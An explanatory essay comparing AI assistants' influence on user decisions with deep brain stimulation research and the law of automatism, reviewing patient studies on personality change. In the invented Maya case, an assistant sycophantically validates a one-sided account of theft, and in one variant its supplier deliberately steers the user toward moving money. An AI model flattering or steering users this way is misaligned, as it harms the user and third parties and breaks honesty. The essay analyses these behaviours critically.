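# Responsibility and authenticity when AI assistance shapes human decisions

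## What are deep brain stimulation, automatism and AI assistance, and why compare them?

An AI assistant is a conversational AI system that informs, advises, drafts or plans for a user who then decides or acts. People consult these systems about job offers, quarrels, symptoms and savings, and some say afterwards that the decision was not really theirs. Two older bodies of thought, one on deep brain stimulation (DBS) and the other on the law of automatism, deal with similar complaints. DBS is a treatment in which implanted electrodes send current to a chosen part of the brain, and some patients have seemed to change in personality after it. Automatism is the legal defence that the accused's body moved without their voluntary control. How much of either body of thought applies to AI assistants is an open question.

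### Deep brain stimulation

Deep brain stimulation uses electrodes inside the brain, connected by cables beneath the skin to a pulse generator under the skin of the chest. The generator sends a continuous signal, and patients or physicians can adjust its frequency, pulse width and amplitude with an external controller (*Deep brain stimulation for the treatment of Alzheimer's disease*). The US Food and Drug Administration has approved the treatment for five conditions: Parkinson's disease, essential tremor, epilepsy, dystonia (muscle contractions that twist the body) and obsessive-compulsive disorder (Johnson, Provenza and colleagues, 2026, *Deep brain stimulation clinical trials*). Researchers are also testing it for depression, post-traumatic stress disorder, Tourette syndrome and early Alzheimer's disease.

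Conventional DBS runs continuously, regardless of the patient's state. A newer form, adaptive DBS, records brain activity and adjusts the current in response. In Parkinson's disease, the signal it usually records is a rhythm of 13 to 30 cycles per second in the subthalamic nucleus, a small structure deep in the brain. This rhythm tracks how badly the patient's movement is impaired. *From deep brain stimulation to brain–computer interfaces* (Mavrych, Bolgova and colleagues, 2026) describes work to extend adaptive DBS to depression and obsessive-compulsive disorder.

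Philosophers became interested in deep brain stimulation because it can change what a patient wants or believes without going through her own capacity to weigh reasons. This is called bypassing, and it happens when stimulation makes someone bolder or more placid. Stopping a tremor is not bypassing, because the patient's wants and beliefs stay the same, but lifting her mood might be.

### Automatism

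Criminal courts punish people for what they do, not for what merely happens to their bodies. In the textbook example, a swarm of bees attacks a driver, her arms jerk, and the car swerves and hits a pedestrian. The defence of automatism allows a court to acquit her because she did not control the movements that turned the wheel.

The automatism defence does not protect a driver who feels herself nodding off, carries on, and is asleep when the car leaves the road. Lawyers call this prior fault, meaning blame for knowingly or carelessly causing one's own later loss of control. The tests for the defence are strict and vary between countries. Automatism matters here because it is the clearest case in law of a movement that comes from a person's body without being that person's act. Someone who reads a chatbot's advice, thinks it over and follows it is in a very different position from the driver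 attacked by bees. Prior fault may be closer to her situation, because a user often helps produce the advice that later misleads her.

### What people use AI assistants for

Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined a random sample of 1 million conversations with Claude, the company's AI assistant, and found that in about 6% of them people wanted a view on what to do next, not only information. The University of Michigan reported that health and wellness accounted for 27% of these requests, careers for 26%, relationships for 12% and personal finance for 11%. Newsday reported OpenAI figures showing that the share of ChatGPT messages unrelated to work rose from about half in August 2024 to 70% by June 2026.

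Requests for personal advice can make up a small share of chatbot conversations even if many users make them. Of the 121 participants surveyed in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), 45% asked a chatbot for advice on personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, and 12% never did. The group was small and used chatbots heavily, so these figures do not describe the general public.

People mostly see AI assistance as help with thinking. In a survey for *LLMs as Oracles* (2026), a study of how people rely on chatbots for subjective personal questions, 83% said they gained new perspectives or possibilities, and 77% said they gained a plan for what to do next. Their reasons for using a chatbot were more mundane. Most turned to it because it was there when they needed it (81%) and because it was faster or easier than asking a person (65%). *Who's in Charge?* (2026), an analysis of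 real conversations, describes some exchanges that went further. The assistant acted as moral arbiter over spending, dating and careers, sometimes across more than 200 messages, while users asked whether they were doing the right thing and adopted its standards as their own.

People often hand whole tasks to AI assistants at work. Marketplace (2025) reported that users did this in almost 40% of interactions with Claude, instead of working through the task with it. This kind of use is central to how *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (Gabriel, Manzini and colleagues, 2024) defines an advanced assistant, as a system that plans and carries out sequences of actions on a user's behalf, in line with the user's expectations. *The Intercepted Self* (Schiller, Signorelli and Stamatiou, 2025) takes "in line with the user's expectations" to mean that users should be able to recognise the assistant's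 actions as something they would or could have done themselves. This is a weaker condition than requiring users to have decided on those actions.

### Five terms that come apart

Writers on brain implants use the central terms differently. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis, quoted in *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity*, defines agency as the ability to make informed and rational choices. That definition makes it hard to describe someone who acts deliberately on bad information. It is more useful to define agency simply as the capacity to form intentions and act on them. By this definition, the driver attacked by bees loses agency for a few seconds, while people who are manic, deceived or angry generally keep it.

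Autonomy requires more than agency. It means governing one's own choices by one's own reasoning, free of coercion and manipulation. A man who gives a robber his wallet has agency, because he forms an intention and acts on it, but he lacks autonomy because the robber coerced him. Richter (2026), in *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces*, disagrees. The victim can still weigh his options and bluff that he has no money, which Richter counts as autonomy at a "strategic" level, below the moral one. The observation is fair, but the word "agency" already covers this kind of reasoning under threat, and the reasoning does not make his choice free.

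In *Neural Implants and the TRICK to Autonomy*, Kiener and Douglas define autonomy as making and executing decisions in line with one's own values, beliefs and preferences, with or without support from others. Autonomy also comes in degrees. The philosopher Joseph Raz named three conditions for it: the ability to plan towards one's goals, an adequate range of options, and freedom from coercion and manipulation. John Danaher, in an essay for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), notes that a person can score high on one of these and low on another. Asking an assistant for advice could easily improve someone's planning while making her less independent.

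Authenticity is the degree to which a desire, value or act is the person's own. A person can fail to govern herself and still act authentically. Richter gives the example of someone who accepts that there are good arguments against eating meat but eats it anyway. Her reasoning does not govern what she eats, yet the lapse is recognisably hers, and nobody would look for an outside cause.

A person is morally responsible for an act if it is fitting to praise or blame them for it. Agency alone does not make someone responsible. Richter discusses a case from the philosopher Alfred Mele in which someone brainwashes a good person into doing something bad. The brainwashed person acts intentionally, on beliefs and desires she now has, but it still seems wrong to blame her.

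Legal liability means being answerable in law for an act or harm, whether or not one is morally to blame. An employer may have to pay for the damage a careless delivery driver causes, even if the employer chose and trained the driver well. A person can also be morally to blame without being legally liable, as when a man breaks his promise to visit a dying friend.

### Three kinds of brain device and three kinds of AI help

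The philosopher Frederic Gilbert distinguished three forms that a predictive brain implant could take, which Danaher's essay explains using epilepsy as the main example. A purely predictive device warns the patient that a seizure is likely. An advisory device also recommends a response, such as taking a particular drug. An automated device detects the coming seizure and intervenes without first warning the patient or seeking consent. An AI assistant can do something roughly similar to each.

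| Brain device | Matching AI help | Example of the AI help | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictive | Supplying information | Explaining what a clause in a contract means | Works out a response and carries it out |
| Advisory | Recommending or drafting | Advising a user to end the contract and writing the notice | Accepts, changes or rejects the advice, then acts |
| Automated | Acting for the user | Sending the notice | Gives permission beforehand and can review the result |

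Some existing brain devices leave it to the patient to act. Gilbert, Cook and colleagues (2017), in *Embodiment and Estrangement*, interviewed six of the fifteen people in the first human trial of one, all with epilepsy that drugs had failed to control. Electrodes on the surface of the brain recorded its activity but delivered no current. Software learned each patient's patterns, and a hand-held unit gave warnings by light or sound so that the patient could take medication or get to a safe place. We can use "advisory implant" for any brain device that reads neural activity and warns or advises the patient without stimulating the brain, including Gilbert's purely predictive devices. Danaher finds the line between predicting and advising blurry, since a seizure warning already implies that the patient ought to do something. A chatbot's summary of "the facts" can likewise imply advice through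 what it includes.

Drafting fits the scheme least well. *LLMs as Oracles* lists ghost-writer as a separate role, alongside evaluator ("Judge whether I was right") and decision-maker ("Decide what I should do"). A seizure warning leaves the patient to act on it, but a drafted letter is already complete, and the user can send it with one click, in words she would never have found and might not have chosen.

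A patient who agrees to an automated device and can revisit that agreement with her doctors may gain control over her life by it, and Danaher compares such a device to a diabetic's insulin pump. An advisory device can leave people so used to following it that they stop questioning its recommendations. The table therefore shouldn't be read as a scale of danger with automation as the worst case. Much depends on what the machine can detect. *Freedom of Thought and Mental Integrity* describes a woman with adaptive DBS for depression who attends a dear friend's funeral. The device treats her grief as a worsening of her illness and counteracts it, and she comes across as detached. Richter traces such failures to missing context, since the device works from a limited set of measurements and can't detect that she is at a funeral. An AI assistant similarly lacks context about people outside the conversation,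 because it has only the user's account of them.

Deep brain stimulation and AI assistance differ in obvious ways. A user can ask an assistant for the other side of the story or close the window, but the woman at the funeral cannot question an electric current. Richter notes that people can usually put other technology aside, at least to a degree, while surgery is hard to undo. But Kiener and Douglas have already compared implants with nudges, which involve no surgery. Nudges are small changes to the setting of a choice, such as putting the salads at the front of a cafeteria. From the debate on nudges, they take the criteria of whether the person can notice the influence, whether it leaves her able to respond to reasons, and how easily she can resist it. These criteria apply as readily to a conversation as to an electrode, so we can use them to test the comparison.

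### The case of Maya

In an invented case, Maya co-owns a shop and has begun to suspect her business partner of taking money from it. For six weeks she describes his behaviour to an AI assistant, reporting each odd receipt but leaving out his explanations. The assistant tells her that he is stealing, drafts a letter accusing him, and advises her to move the shop's money to her own account. Maya sends the letter and moves the money, but the accusation is false.

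In Gilbert's terms, the assistant's help was advisory throughout. It evaluated, drafted and recommended, but Maya took both steps herself, knowing what she was doing, so her agency is not in doubt. Her autonomy and the authenticity of her choice are harder to judge, and they may depend on facts about the assistant that she could not see.

Suppose first that the AI assistant had offered both sides. It told Maya that it had heard only her version, gave innocent explanations for the receipts and suggested that she go through the books with him. She went ahead anyway.

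Or suppose that the assistant flattered Maya without anyone intending it to. Its developers had trained it to give answers that users like, and Maya liked to hear that she was right. Researchers call this tendency sycophancy, and Anthropic's study of personal guidance measured it as excessive validation or praise. Sycophancy is one form of steering, which is influence by an AI assistant that moves a choice in a particular direction, whether or not anyone intends it.

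In the last variant, the supplier deliberately tuned the assistant to push Maya towards moving the money, perhaps because it earns a fee on new accounts. The nearest parallel among implants is the unauthorised control of another person's brain implant, which Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018) call brainjacking in *Brainjacking in deep brain stimulation and autonomy*. The parallel is imperfect because, unlike a hacker who breaks into an implant, the supplier controls its own product from the start, and Maya chose to use it.

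The letter, the transfer and the injury to Maya's partner are the same in every version. If our verdict on whether the decision was hers, or on who is responsible for it, changes between versions, the reason must be how the influence reached her or who was behind it.

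## Do brain implants change who people are?

Whether Maya's decision was her own seemed to depend on how the assistant's influence reached her. Deep brain stimulation can change people without offering them any reasons. Many philosophers have written as though it regularly alters personality, on weaker evidence than the volume of their writing suggests. Some patients say that they became someone else, and their families sometimes agree, but the studies are small, few have a comparison group, and Parkinson's disease and its drugs can also change people. An epilepsy implant that only gave warnings is more like an AI assistant, and one of its users felt transformed although it sent no current into her brain.

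### What patients report after stimulation

Schüpbach, Gargiulo and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease*, followed 29 patients who received stimulation of the subthalamic nucleus. They tested movement, cognition, mood, quality of life and social adjustment before the operation and 18 to 24 months after it, and they held long unstructured interviews. The patients' movement improved markedly, yet some were distressed and said they no longer felt like themselves.

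The researchers who collected these remarks leaned towards explaining them by patients' trouble fitting back into ordinary life, rather than by the current altering their personalities. Agid and colleagues (2006), in *Neurosurgery in Parkinson's disease*, looked at patients' personal, family and working lives two years after the same operation and came to a similar view. A couple who have arranged their marriage around an illness may struggle when it recedes, whether or not an implant was the cause.

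In *I Miss Being Me* (2017), Gilbert, Goddard and colleagues directly asked 17 Australians with Parkinson's disease about their sense of self, one to six years after surgery. Eight described some self-estrangement, the feeling of no longer being oneself. The feeling varied in strength and came and went. Some felt they were losing control, while others felt stronger and more capable than they really were.

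The worst case was a woman who had surgery at 52. She developed mania, attempted suicide and could not control her temper, and her children told her they did not recognise her. "I can't be the real me anymore," she said. When asked whether the implant felt like part of her, she said she hated it and wished she could pull it out.

Another woman felt 15 years younger after her operation. She tried to move a pool table, ruptured a disc in her back and spent two months in a wheelchair. She accepted that lifting the table was her own fault, but she blamed the stimulation for the confidence that made her try. On a day when her stimulation had gone up, a third patient set out on foot to join her husband, who was several days' walk away. "I knew I wasn't me and there was nothing I could do about it," she said. She found the effect easier to recognise than the effect of her drugs, which came on gradually.

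Gilbert and colleagues also noticed that the only patients who reported estrangement were those who had felt that Parkinson's disease intruded on their lives. Of these 13 patients, eight reported estrangement and five gave accounts too unclear to classify. The other four patients, who had felt that the disease did not intrude, reported no estrangement. This pattern is suggestive but not firm. If we count the five unclear patients as not estranged, chance alone would produce this result about one time in nineteen. The patients also described their earlier attitude to the illness only after surgery, when the outcome could have affected their memories.

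Psychiatric patients have given happier accounts. For *Becoming more oneself?* (2017), De Haan, Rietveld and colleagues interviewed 18 people in the Netherlands who were receiving DBS for severe obsessive-compulsive disorder. Thirteen said they had become more themselves, four said they had not changed, and one said she had become less herself. Some of the thirteen called themselves different people and others insisted they were the same, but they meant much the same thing, that the illness had hidden who they were and now hid it less. One woman, Lea, said her compulsions used to be in front, with Lea somewhere behind them, and that Lea had now come to the foreground.

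The woman who felt less herself had developed a short temper, and a therapist who had known her since she was 15 agreed that it was new. She had also felt a surge of sexual desire that seemed to belong to somebody standing next to her. After her treatment team adjusted the settings, she said, "now it's me again". Another patient, whom the researchers call Janet, became more outspoken, lost friends and took less interest in other people. She did not like all of these changes, but she thought they showed who she really was. She believed the disorder had made her adjust too much to others. Patients can dislike a change and still regard it as their own, which complicates theories of the true self.

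A man called Adrian changed the most. He had developed the disorder at 13 and lived with it for more than 45 years. Within minutes of the stimulation starting, someone asked whether he had noticed that he was completely different, and he agreed that he was. He lost about 95% of his compulsions. He had grown up listening to the Rolling Stones and the Beatles, but after the operation he found himself listening to Johnny Cash. He spoke of "Adrian-1" and "Adrian-2", but he believed Adrian-2 was the man he would have been without the illness, partly because he had begun to do things his father used to do.

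Adrian's wife was glad that he suffered less, but felt that he was not the man she had married. He talked to strangers in shops, didn't notice when people were annoyed, and told friends at length about the latest deep brain stimulation research without asking about their lives. The couple tried other settings, but his compulsions came back immediately each time. Adrian had had the disorder throughout his adult life, so neither of them could tell from memory whether the treatment had brought back his real personality or given him a new one.

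De Haan and colleagues chose participants for variety, and therapists sometimes recommended patients who had unusual experiences or expressed themselves well. The figure of 13 out of 18 is therefore not a reliable estimate of how often DBS makes people feel more themselves. A simple explanation for the contrast with Parkinson's disease is that people with obsessive-compulsive disorder want treatment to change how they think and feel, while people with Parkinson's mostly want to move better. The neurosurgeon Donatus Cyron made this point in *Mental Side Effects of Deep Brain Stimulation (DBS) for Movement Disorders* (2016), writing that psychological effects are not an obvious "part of the deal" for Parkinson's patients.

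### Did the ethics literature outrun its evidence?

In *Deflating the "DBS causes personality changes" bubble* (2018), Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen reviewed more than 1,535 articles for evidence that deep brain stimulation (DBS) changes personality, identity, agency, authenticity, autonomy or the self. They found a growing number of theoretical papers about such changes but very few primary studies to support them. Only 12.5% of the first-hand studies gave significant evidence of a link, and the eight primary studies that investigated the question all lacked a control group. Philosophers also relied on reports of single patients, which cannot show whether a change would have happened without DBS.

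Frederic Gilbert, the first author of this critique, had also led the interviews with the 17 Australian patients. He did not deny that people feel changed after surgery, but he objected that philosophers had concluded without evidence that the surgery caused the change, and he thought this mistake could hurt people. In *Deflating the Deep Brain Stimulation Causes Personality Changes Bubble* (2020), a later reply to their commentators, the three critics argued that fear might lead patients to delay or refuse a useful operation, and that researchers who spread unsupported claims would bear much of the responsibility. In *Pragmatism and the importance of interdisciplinary teams* (2019), Kubu, Ford and colleagues also worried about unjustified fear.

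A later review supports the critics on personality traits. Wilt, Merner and colleagues (2021), in *Does Personality Change Follow Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson's Disease Patients?*, separated three layers of personality: broad traits such as extraversion, a person's goals and values, and the story she tells about her life. They found little evidence that traits change after DBS, but they also found only one randomised trial, and most samples were too small to detect any but the strongest effects. Patients fairly consistently felt that they had made progress on their goals in daily routines, work, relationships and leisure.

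The distinction between layers helps reconcile the questionnaires with the interviews. A patient's extraversion score might stay the same even though she feels that her life no longer forms a coherent story. Standard scales use the same questions for everyone, so they may miss what matters most to her. She can raise it in an interview, but interviews can't show how common it is.

Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues (2018), in *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality*, accepted that the changes seem fairly rare and that philosophers need better data, but they gave less weight to what causes the changes. Suppose a patient becomes reckless after surgery. The current may have caused this directly, or she may be reacting to feeling well for the first time in years. Her doctors have to deal with the recklessness in either case. Knowing the cause would help them choose between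 DBS and an equally safe and effective treatment, but most patients who receive DBS have no such alternative.

One objection to this reply is that DBS then raises no special problem, since any treatment that works well enough might change a person. Pugh and colleagues answered that stimulation usually continues until somebody decides to stop it, whereas a drug wears off and the patient decides each day, even if only by habit, to take the next dose. A DBS patient therefore decides whether to keep the treatment while she is under its influence, and she may seldom experience life without it.

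Pugh and colleagues are right about what doctors need to know, but the cause of a change matters more when we ask whose decision it was. A woman whose tremor stops may become bolder because she notices what she can now do, and she could give reasons for her boldness. If the implant's current made her bold directly, it bypassed her reasoning. She might behave the same way in both cases, but only the first resembles learning something from an adviser.

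### Why the cause is hard to establish

Parkinson's disease affects the mind, and so can the drugs that treat it. Wilt and colleagues report estimates that 30–40% of patients have depression or anxiety and 17–70% have apathy. According to Gilbert and colleagues, almost 17% of patients who take dopamine agonists, a common class of Parkinson's drug, develop a disorder such as compulsive gambling, shopping or eating. When DBS works, doctors often reduce the medication, which can cause apathy. A patient who becomes listless after surgery may therefore be reacting to the stimulation, the lower dose or the progression of the disease.

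Similar difficulties arise in psychiatry. The Dutch patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder received cognitive behavioural therapy as part of the same treatment, and many still took medication. They also had the attention of a specialist team and the hope raised by an exceptional treatment. De Haan and colleagues cite a trial in severe depression that shows how much these other factors can matter. After 16 weeks, 3 of 15 patients with active stimulation had responded, and so had 2 of 14 whose implants were not stimulating. Another depression trial did find a difference between real and sham stimulation, so the effect is not always placebo.

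An obvious test is to switch the current on and off in the same patient and see what changes. Pugh and colleagues worked through three possible results.

| Current on | Current off | What the result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Personality changes but symptoms do not improve | The personality change disappears | The current changes personality directly |
| Symptoms improve but personality does not change | No personality change | Recovery need not change personality |
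| Symptoms improve and personality changes | The personality change disappears | Either the current or the recovery could be responsible |

Personality changes often accompany relief from symptoms, so many patients would show the result in the last row. To interpret that result, researchers would need a comparison group of people who were equally ill at the start and recovered equally well by other means. Few such people exist, because DBS is usually a last resort. A change that persists after the stimulation is turned off is no easier to interpret, since stimulation may alter the connections between brain cells over time.

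The timing of a personality change sometimes helps to show whether stimulation caused it directly. Cyron described patients who became reckless drivers or turned aggressive and contemptuous towards their spouses. In some cases doctors moved the active electrode contacts so that they no longer stimulated the subthalamic nucleus, and the aggression subsided within hours. Marriages and people's views of their illness don't readjust that quickly, so the current itself was probably responsible. Cyron was writing from clinical experience and gave no figures. A direct effect is also plausible in the case of a Dutch patient, discussed in the next section, whose stimulation made him manic.

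Stray current is a likely cause of such personality changes. The brain circuits that control movement run alongside others that deal with emotion and self-restraint, and in a structure as small as the subthalamic nucleus, current can spread from one to the other. Newer electrodes let doctors steer the current. If steering removed a personality change while keeping the relief from symptoms, that would be good evidence that stray current had caused it.

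Courts and inquests sometimes have to reach a decision before better evidence is available. After a patient with a brain implant died by suicide in Australia, a coroner found in 2014 that the changes in the patient after the operation were more likely than not due to deep brain stimulation in "significant but unquantifiable measure". It may not be possible to conclude more than this about a single patient.

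Researchers also have to decide whether to believe patients or their relatives when the two disagree. De Haan and colleagues describe a study of 40 people with Parkinson's disease three months after surgery. Relatives reported that the patients had become more impulsive and less thoughtful, but the patients did not report these changes. Stimulation that makes someone careless may also make her less likely to notice it, much as a drunk person can feel sober. Similarly, a patient in a mild manic state will rate her quality of life highly because she is euphoric, even while her family despairs.

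Relatives are not neutral witnesses either. Some never knew the patient without the illness, and some are worse off after the recovery, for example when a once-compliant spouse starts to argue. *Current Neuroethical Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Neuromodulation for Neuropsychiatric Disorders* (Shaw, Pyreddy and colleagues, 2025) mentions a woman with severe Tourette syndrome who preferred the more "normal" self she had after DBS. Her family was worried because her political and religious views had changed. People also change such views without surgery, so we can't tell from the family's reaction alone whether the electrodes were responsible.

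### Evidence from 2025

Two studies published in 2025 added the comparison groups that earlier work had mostly lacked. *Personality Trait Changes After Device-Aided Therapy* (Scharfenort, Hernström and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 Parkinson's patients who had DBS with 15 who had a pump that delivers the drug levodopa into the intestine. Each patient marked whether each of 44 characteristics had increased, decreased or stayed the same since treatment began. A close relative, usually a spouse, did the same for the patient.

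Among the DBS patients, 12 of 17 said they had become less extraverted, and 13 of the relatives said the same. Eleven patients and 14 relatives reported more neuroticism, the trait of being anxious and emotionally unstable. But the pump patients, who had no electrodes in their brains, had also changed. Ten of those 15 reported becoming less conscientious, eight reported more neuroticism, and 11 of their relatives reported each change. The disease or its drugs may therefore explain part of the changes in both groups.

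Patients and relatives disagreed clearly about only one trait. Eight DBS patients thought they had become more agreeable, while seven relatives thought the patient had become less agreeable (the paper's abstract gives four). The difference was statistically significant (p = 0.008), but this is weaker evidence than it looks because the researchers compared patients with relatives on five traits in two groups. Even if there were no real differences, ten independent comparisons would produce at least one result this strong about 8% of the time.

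The study relied on patients' memories from before treatment, which the typical DBS patient had started four years earlier and the typical pump patient only six months earlier. Patients were not randomly assigned to the two treatments. Seven of the 17 DBS patients said their movement had worsened since treatment began, although DBS usually improves it. They were probably describing the effects of several years of a progressive disease as well as those of the operation.

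Arten and Hamdan (2025), in *Effects of deep brain stimulation on personality and executive function*, tested 69 people in Brazil: 23 with Parkinson's disease who had deep brain stimulation (DBS) and medication, 23 with Parkinson's who had medication only, and 23 healthy people. Both patient groups were less agreeable and less conscientious than the healthy group. The DBS group differed from the medication group on one trait, extraversion, where the DBS group averaged 23.0, the medication group 27.6, and the healthy group 29.8.

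Lower extraversion appears in both studies. Scharfenort and colleagues suggest that the cut in medication after DBS may partly explain it. That explanation does not fit the Brazilian patients well, since the two groups were taking similar doses. But the DBS group had been ill for an average of 17 years, compared with 8.7 for the medication group, and had more symptoms of depression. Nobody had measured their personalities before surgery. Arten and Hamdan concluded that DBS had no significant effect on personality, and their design could not have shown that DBS caused personality changes.

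The imbalance that Gilbert, Viana and Ineichen complained of persists. Shaw and colleagues reviewed 77 papers from 2014 to 2024 on the ethics of treating psychiatric conditions by altering brain activity. Sixty-five were reviews, commentaries and other opinion pieces, ten were interview studies, and two contained original quantitative data. The best evidence that electrical current changes people directly still comes from sudden episodes after a change to the implant's settings. Nobody has shown that the current has a lasting effect on the typical patient's personality.

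### An implant that only gave warnings

The advisory implant for epilepsy sent no current into the brain, so its effects on patients must have come from its warnings or from the experience of having surgery and living with the device. It is the closest clinical parallel to an AI assistant because in both cases a person receives information from a machine and decides what to do with it.

Leads ran from the electrodes on the surface of the brain through the neck to a unit below the collarbone, which sent readings wirelessly to the hand-held device. The trial was meant to test whether the implant was safe and could predict seizures. Gilbert and colleagues asked six of the 15 patients how it had affected their sense of self. They spoke to five in person for about an hour each and corresponded with the sixth by email.

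Four of the six gained confidence or a sense of control. Epilepsy had made their days unpredictable, and the device let them plan. Patient 1 took up activities such as cricket and reported now being able to "push on", but did not feel changed as a person. Patient 4 ignored the warnings and carried on as before, which is not possible with an implant that sends electric current into the brain.

Patient 6 had always hated her epilepsy, which had brought her depression and teasing. The device felt "like an alien at first", but she later compared it to a teddy bear because it lay beside her every night. She slept better, baked and showered safely, and felt she made better decisions. Eventually she stopped thinking of it as equipment. She said "It was me, it became me" and "with this device I found myself". She also said that nothing could stop her, which Gilbert and colleagues took as a possible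 sign that she overestimated her abilities.

Patient 3 had coped with epilepsy since the age of 16 by pretending it did not exist. Her device was "always beeping and always red", and it made her feel sick all the time instead of only during a seizure. She hid it from other people. She became depressed, as she had been before the trial, and said she had no control over what she was going to do.

The same kind of information affected the two women in opposite ways because of what each already thought about her illness. Patient 6 wanted to defeat her epilepsy, and the warnings helped her do it. Patient 3 had come to see herself as someone without epilepsy, and every beep contradicted that. A warning that is nearly always on is also hard to act on, because it doesn't show which hours are safe. The warnings didn't bypass either woman's reasoning, and they hurt Patient 3 partly because she understood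 them.

Her case also shows why we should be careful with people's reports of control. The implant could not move her limbs or give her a desire. She could still form intentions and act on them, so she kept her agency in the sense used here, even though she felt she had lost it. Patient 6's feeling of mastery is no better a measure of agency. When someone says that an AI assistant made a decision for her, that is good evidence of how the decision felt, but it does not settle whether she was able to make it herself.

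The implant also differs from an AI assistant in ways that limit the comparison. It forecast one kind of event, gave no reasons, and could not flatter the patient, who could check the forecast against what happened next. An AI assistant can argue for its advice on almost any subject, adapt to what the user seems to want, and give opinions the user may never be able to check, such as on a marriage or a business partner. Patient 4 found it easy to ignore a light and a beep. A well-argued paragraph might be harder to ignore, but the reader can also dispute its reasoning.

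One of the six patients interviewed suffered serious distress, but six patients are too few to establish how often advisory implants harm people. Even if the researchers had picked them at random from a large population, the result would fit a true rate anywhere from under 1% to 64%. The patients were also unusual because they had volunteered for experimental brain surgery. Gilbert and colleagues acknowledge that the interviews can't establish what caused the distress, since Patient 3 had been depressed before.

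A small sample can refute a general claim. Patients 3 and 6 count against the claim that a device can disturb a person's sense of self only by stimulating her brain. Long interviews can also reveal effects that questionnaires would miss, such as a patient thinking that the machine is her, which no standard scale has an item for.

Removing an implant can also do harm. Gilbert, Ienca and Cook (2023), in *How I became myself after merging with a computer*, followed one woman from the epilepsy trial over six years. With the implant, she felt more capable of acting and had a stronger sense of continuity in her life. After its removal, she reported lasting trauma, connected with a feeling that this continuity had broken. They describe her case as the first reported of its kind, and argue that removal robbed her of abilities the device had given her and may have infringed her rights.

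This is one person's account, and part of her distress may have been what anyone would feel on losing a treatment that worked, such as an effective epilepsy drug. But the implant only warned her of seizures and never treated them, and she had come to depend on it so heavily that living without it again felt like losing part of herself. People can come to rely on an AI assistant in a similar way, and its supplier can change or withdraw it without surgery.

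## What makes a changed preference a person's own?

A 62-year-old Dutch man became manic because of the deep brain stimulation he had been receiving for three years to treat advanced Parkinson's disease. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas about himself and ran up serious debts, and a mood stabiliser did not help. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he could not leave his bed. They found no setting that controlled these symptoms without making him manic.

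The psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and his co-authors, who described the case in *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), saw only two options. The man could live in a nursing home with a clear mind, or in a chronic psychiatric ward with reasonable movement. They asked him to choose while the stimulation was off, when they considered him competent to decide. He chose the ward, and they had him legally committed there.

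### Can authenticity and autonomy conflict?

The philosopher Felicitas Kraemer discussed this patient in *Authenticity or autonomy?* (2013). She argued that respecting someone's autonomy, by which she meant mental competence, can conflict with respecting their authenticity. The man was competent only with the stimulation off, but he may have felt like himself only with it on.

Kraemer argued in *Me, Myself and My Brain Implant* (2011) that doctors and philosophers should pay attention to feelings of authenticity and alienation. Zawadzki (2021), in *Dimensions of the Threat to the Self Posed by Deep Brain Stimulation*, describes two of Kraemer's examples, both Parkinson's patients. After treatment, an accountant said he had been asleep during his years of illness and would now take his life in hand. A journalist had given her life a purpose by fighting the disease. Treatment greatly improved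 her movement, but she found she had nothing left to struggle against and that her life was empty. Kraemer thought treatment had reconnected the accountant with his true self and alienated the journalist from hers.

Unlike these two patients, the Dutch man did not describe how he felt. Richter objects that Kraemer's reading of his case is speculative, since he never said that he felt authentic while manic. Kraemer herself had called it "at least a possibility". He may have chosen stimulation simply because it let him move and look after himself instead of lying in bed, which he could want without believing that his manic self was the real one.

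The philosopher Walter Glannon treated the case as a puzzle about autonomy alone, because the man made an autonomous decision that would take away his capacity to make later ones. His reading fits the known facts better. People make a similar but smaller decision when they consent to a general anaesthetic, although they expect to wake up.

Kraemer's general claim could be true even if this patient is a poor example of it. Wardrope replied to her in *Authenticity and autonomy in deep-brain stimulation* (2014) that autonomy requires both competence and authenticity, so any conflict between them lies within autonomy. Their disagreement is partly about words. Either way, the wishes a person forms while competent may differ from the wishes that feel most like her own, and other people may have to decide which to follow.

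Feelings alone cannot settle whether a changed preference is a person's own. Mania can make people feel more like themselves than ever. Maya, the shop owner who came to believe that her business partner was stealing, may have felt no estrangement from her distrust while the AI assistant was encouraging it. A theory of authenticity has to explain when the feeling that a preference is one's own is correct.

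### Discovering a self or creating one

In *Clarifying the Normative Significance of 'Personality Changes' Following Deep Brain Stimulation*, Pugh (2020) separates theories based on what has changed in a person from theories based on how the change came about. Essentialism is the first kind. Essentialists believe each person has a true self, a deep and stable core that she discovers rather than chooses. They consider a new desire hers if it fits that core.

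Essentialism allows for drastic change. Scrooge, the miser in *A Christmas Carol*, becomes generous overnight, and an essentialist can say that he was never a miser at heart and that the ghosts helped him discover this. Most of the Dutch patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder similarly described their recovery as the return of someone the illness had hidden.

It is hard to know what belongs to the core. *Deep Brain Stimulation, Authenticity and Value* (Pugh, Maslen and Savulescu, 2017) describes research by the psychologist George Newman and colleagues showing that people tend to count the traits they approve of, especially moral ones, as the "true self", whether they are judging themselves or somebody else. There may still be a core, but this tendency makes people's testimony about it hard to trust. A daughter who says that her father has not been himself since his operation may partly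 mean that she disapproves of how he now behaves.

Other philosophers hold that people create themselves through what they choose to endorse. For Harry Frankfurt, a desire is authentic if the person endorses it wholeheartedly. A 70-year-old man with Parkinson's disease became hypersexual after deep brain stimulation and insisted that his wife satisfy him. Afterwards he would return to normal and admit that he could not control the urges, which he did not want. On Frankfurt's view, the urges were not his own because he did not endorse them. He resembled Frankfurt's "unwilling addict", who craves a drug but wishes he didn't.

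David DeGrazia holds that a person's project of changing herself is authentic if it is honest and autonomous, which requires more than endorsing the change. The project is autonomous if she chooses it because she prefers it, identifies with that preference, and did not come to identify with it mainly through influences she would find alienating on careful reflection. A convert who learns that a cult deliberately deprived her of sleep might disown her conversion on these grounds, even if it felt sincere.

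Alexandre Erler and Tony Hope objected that such theories wrongly put endorsement before authenticity. Suppose a woman with anorexia wonders whether her desire to be thin is really hers. Telling her that whatever she endorses after careful reflection will be authentic does not help, because she wants to know which desires are hers before she decides what to endorse. Her illness may also have shaped her reflection as much as it shaped the desire.

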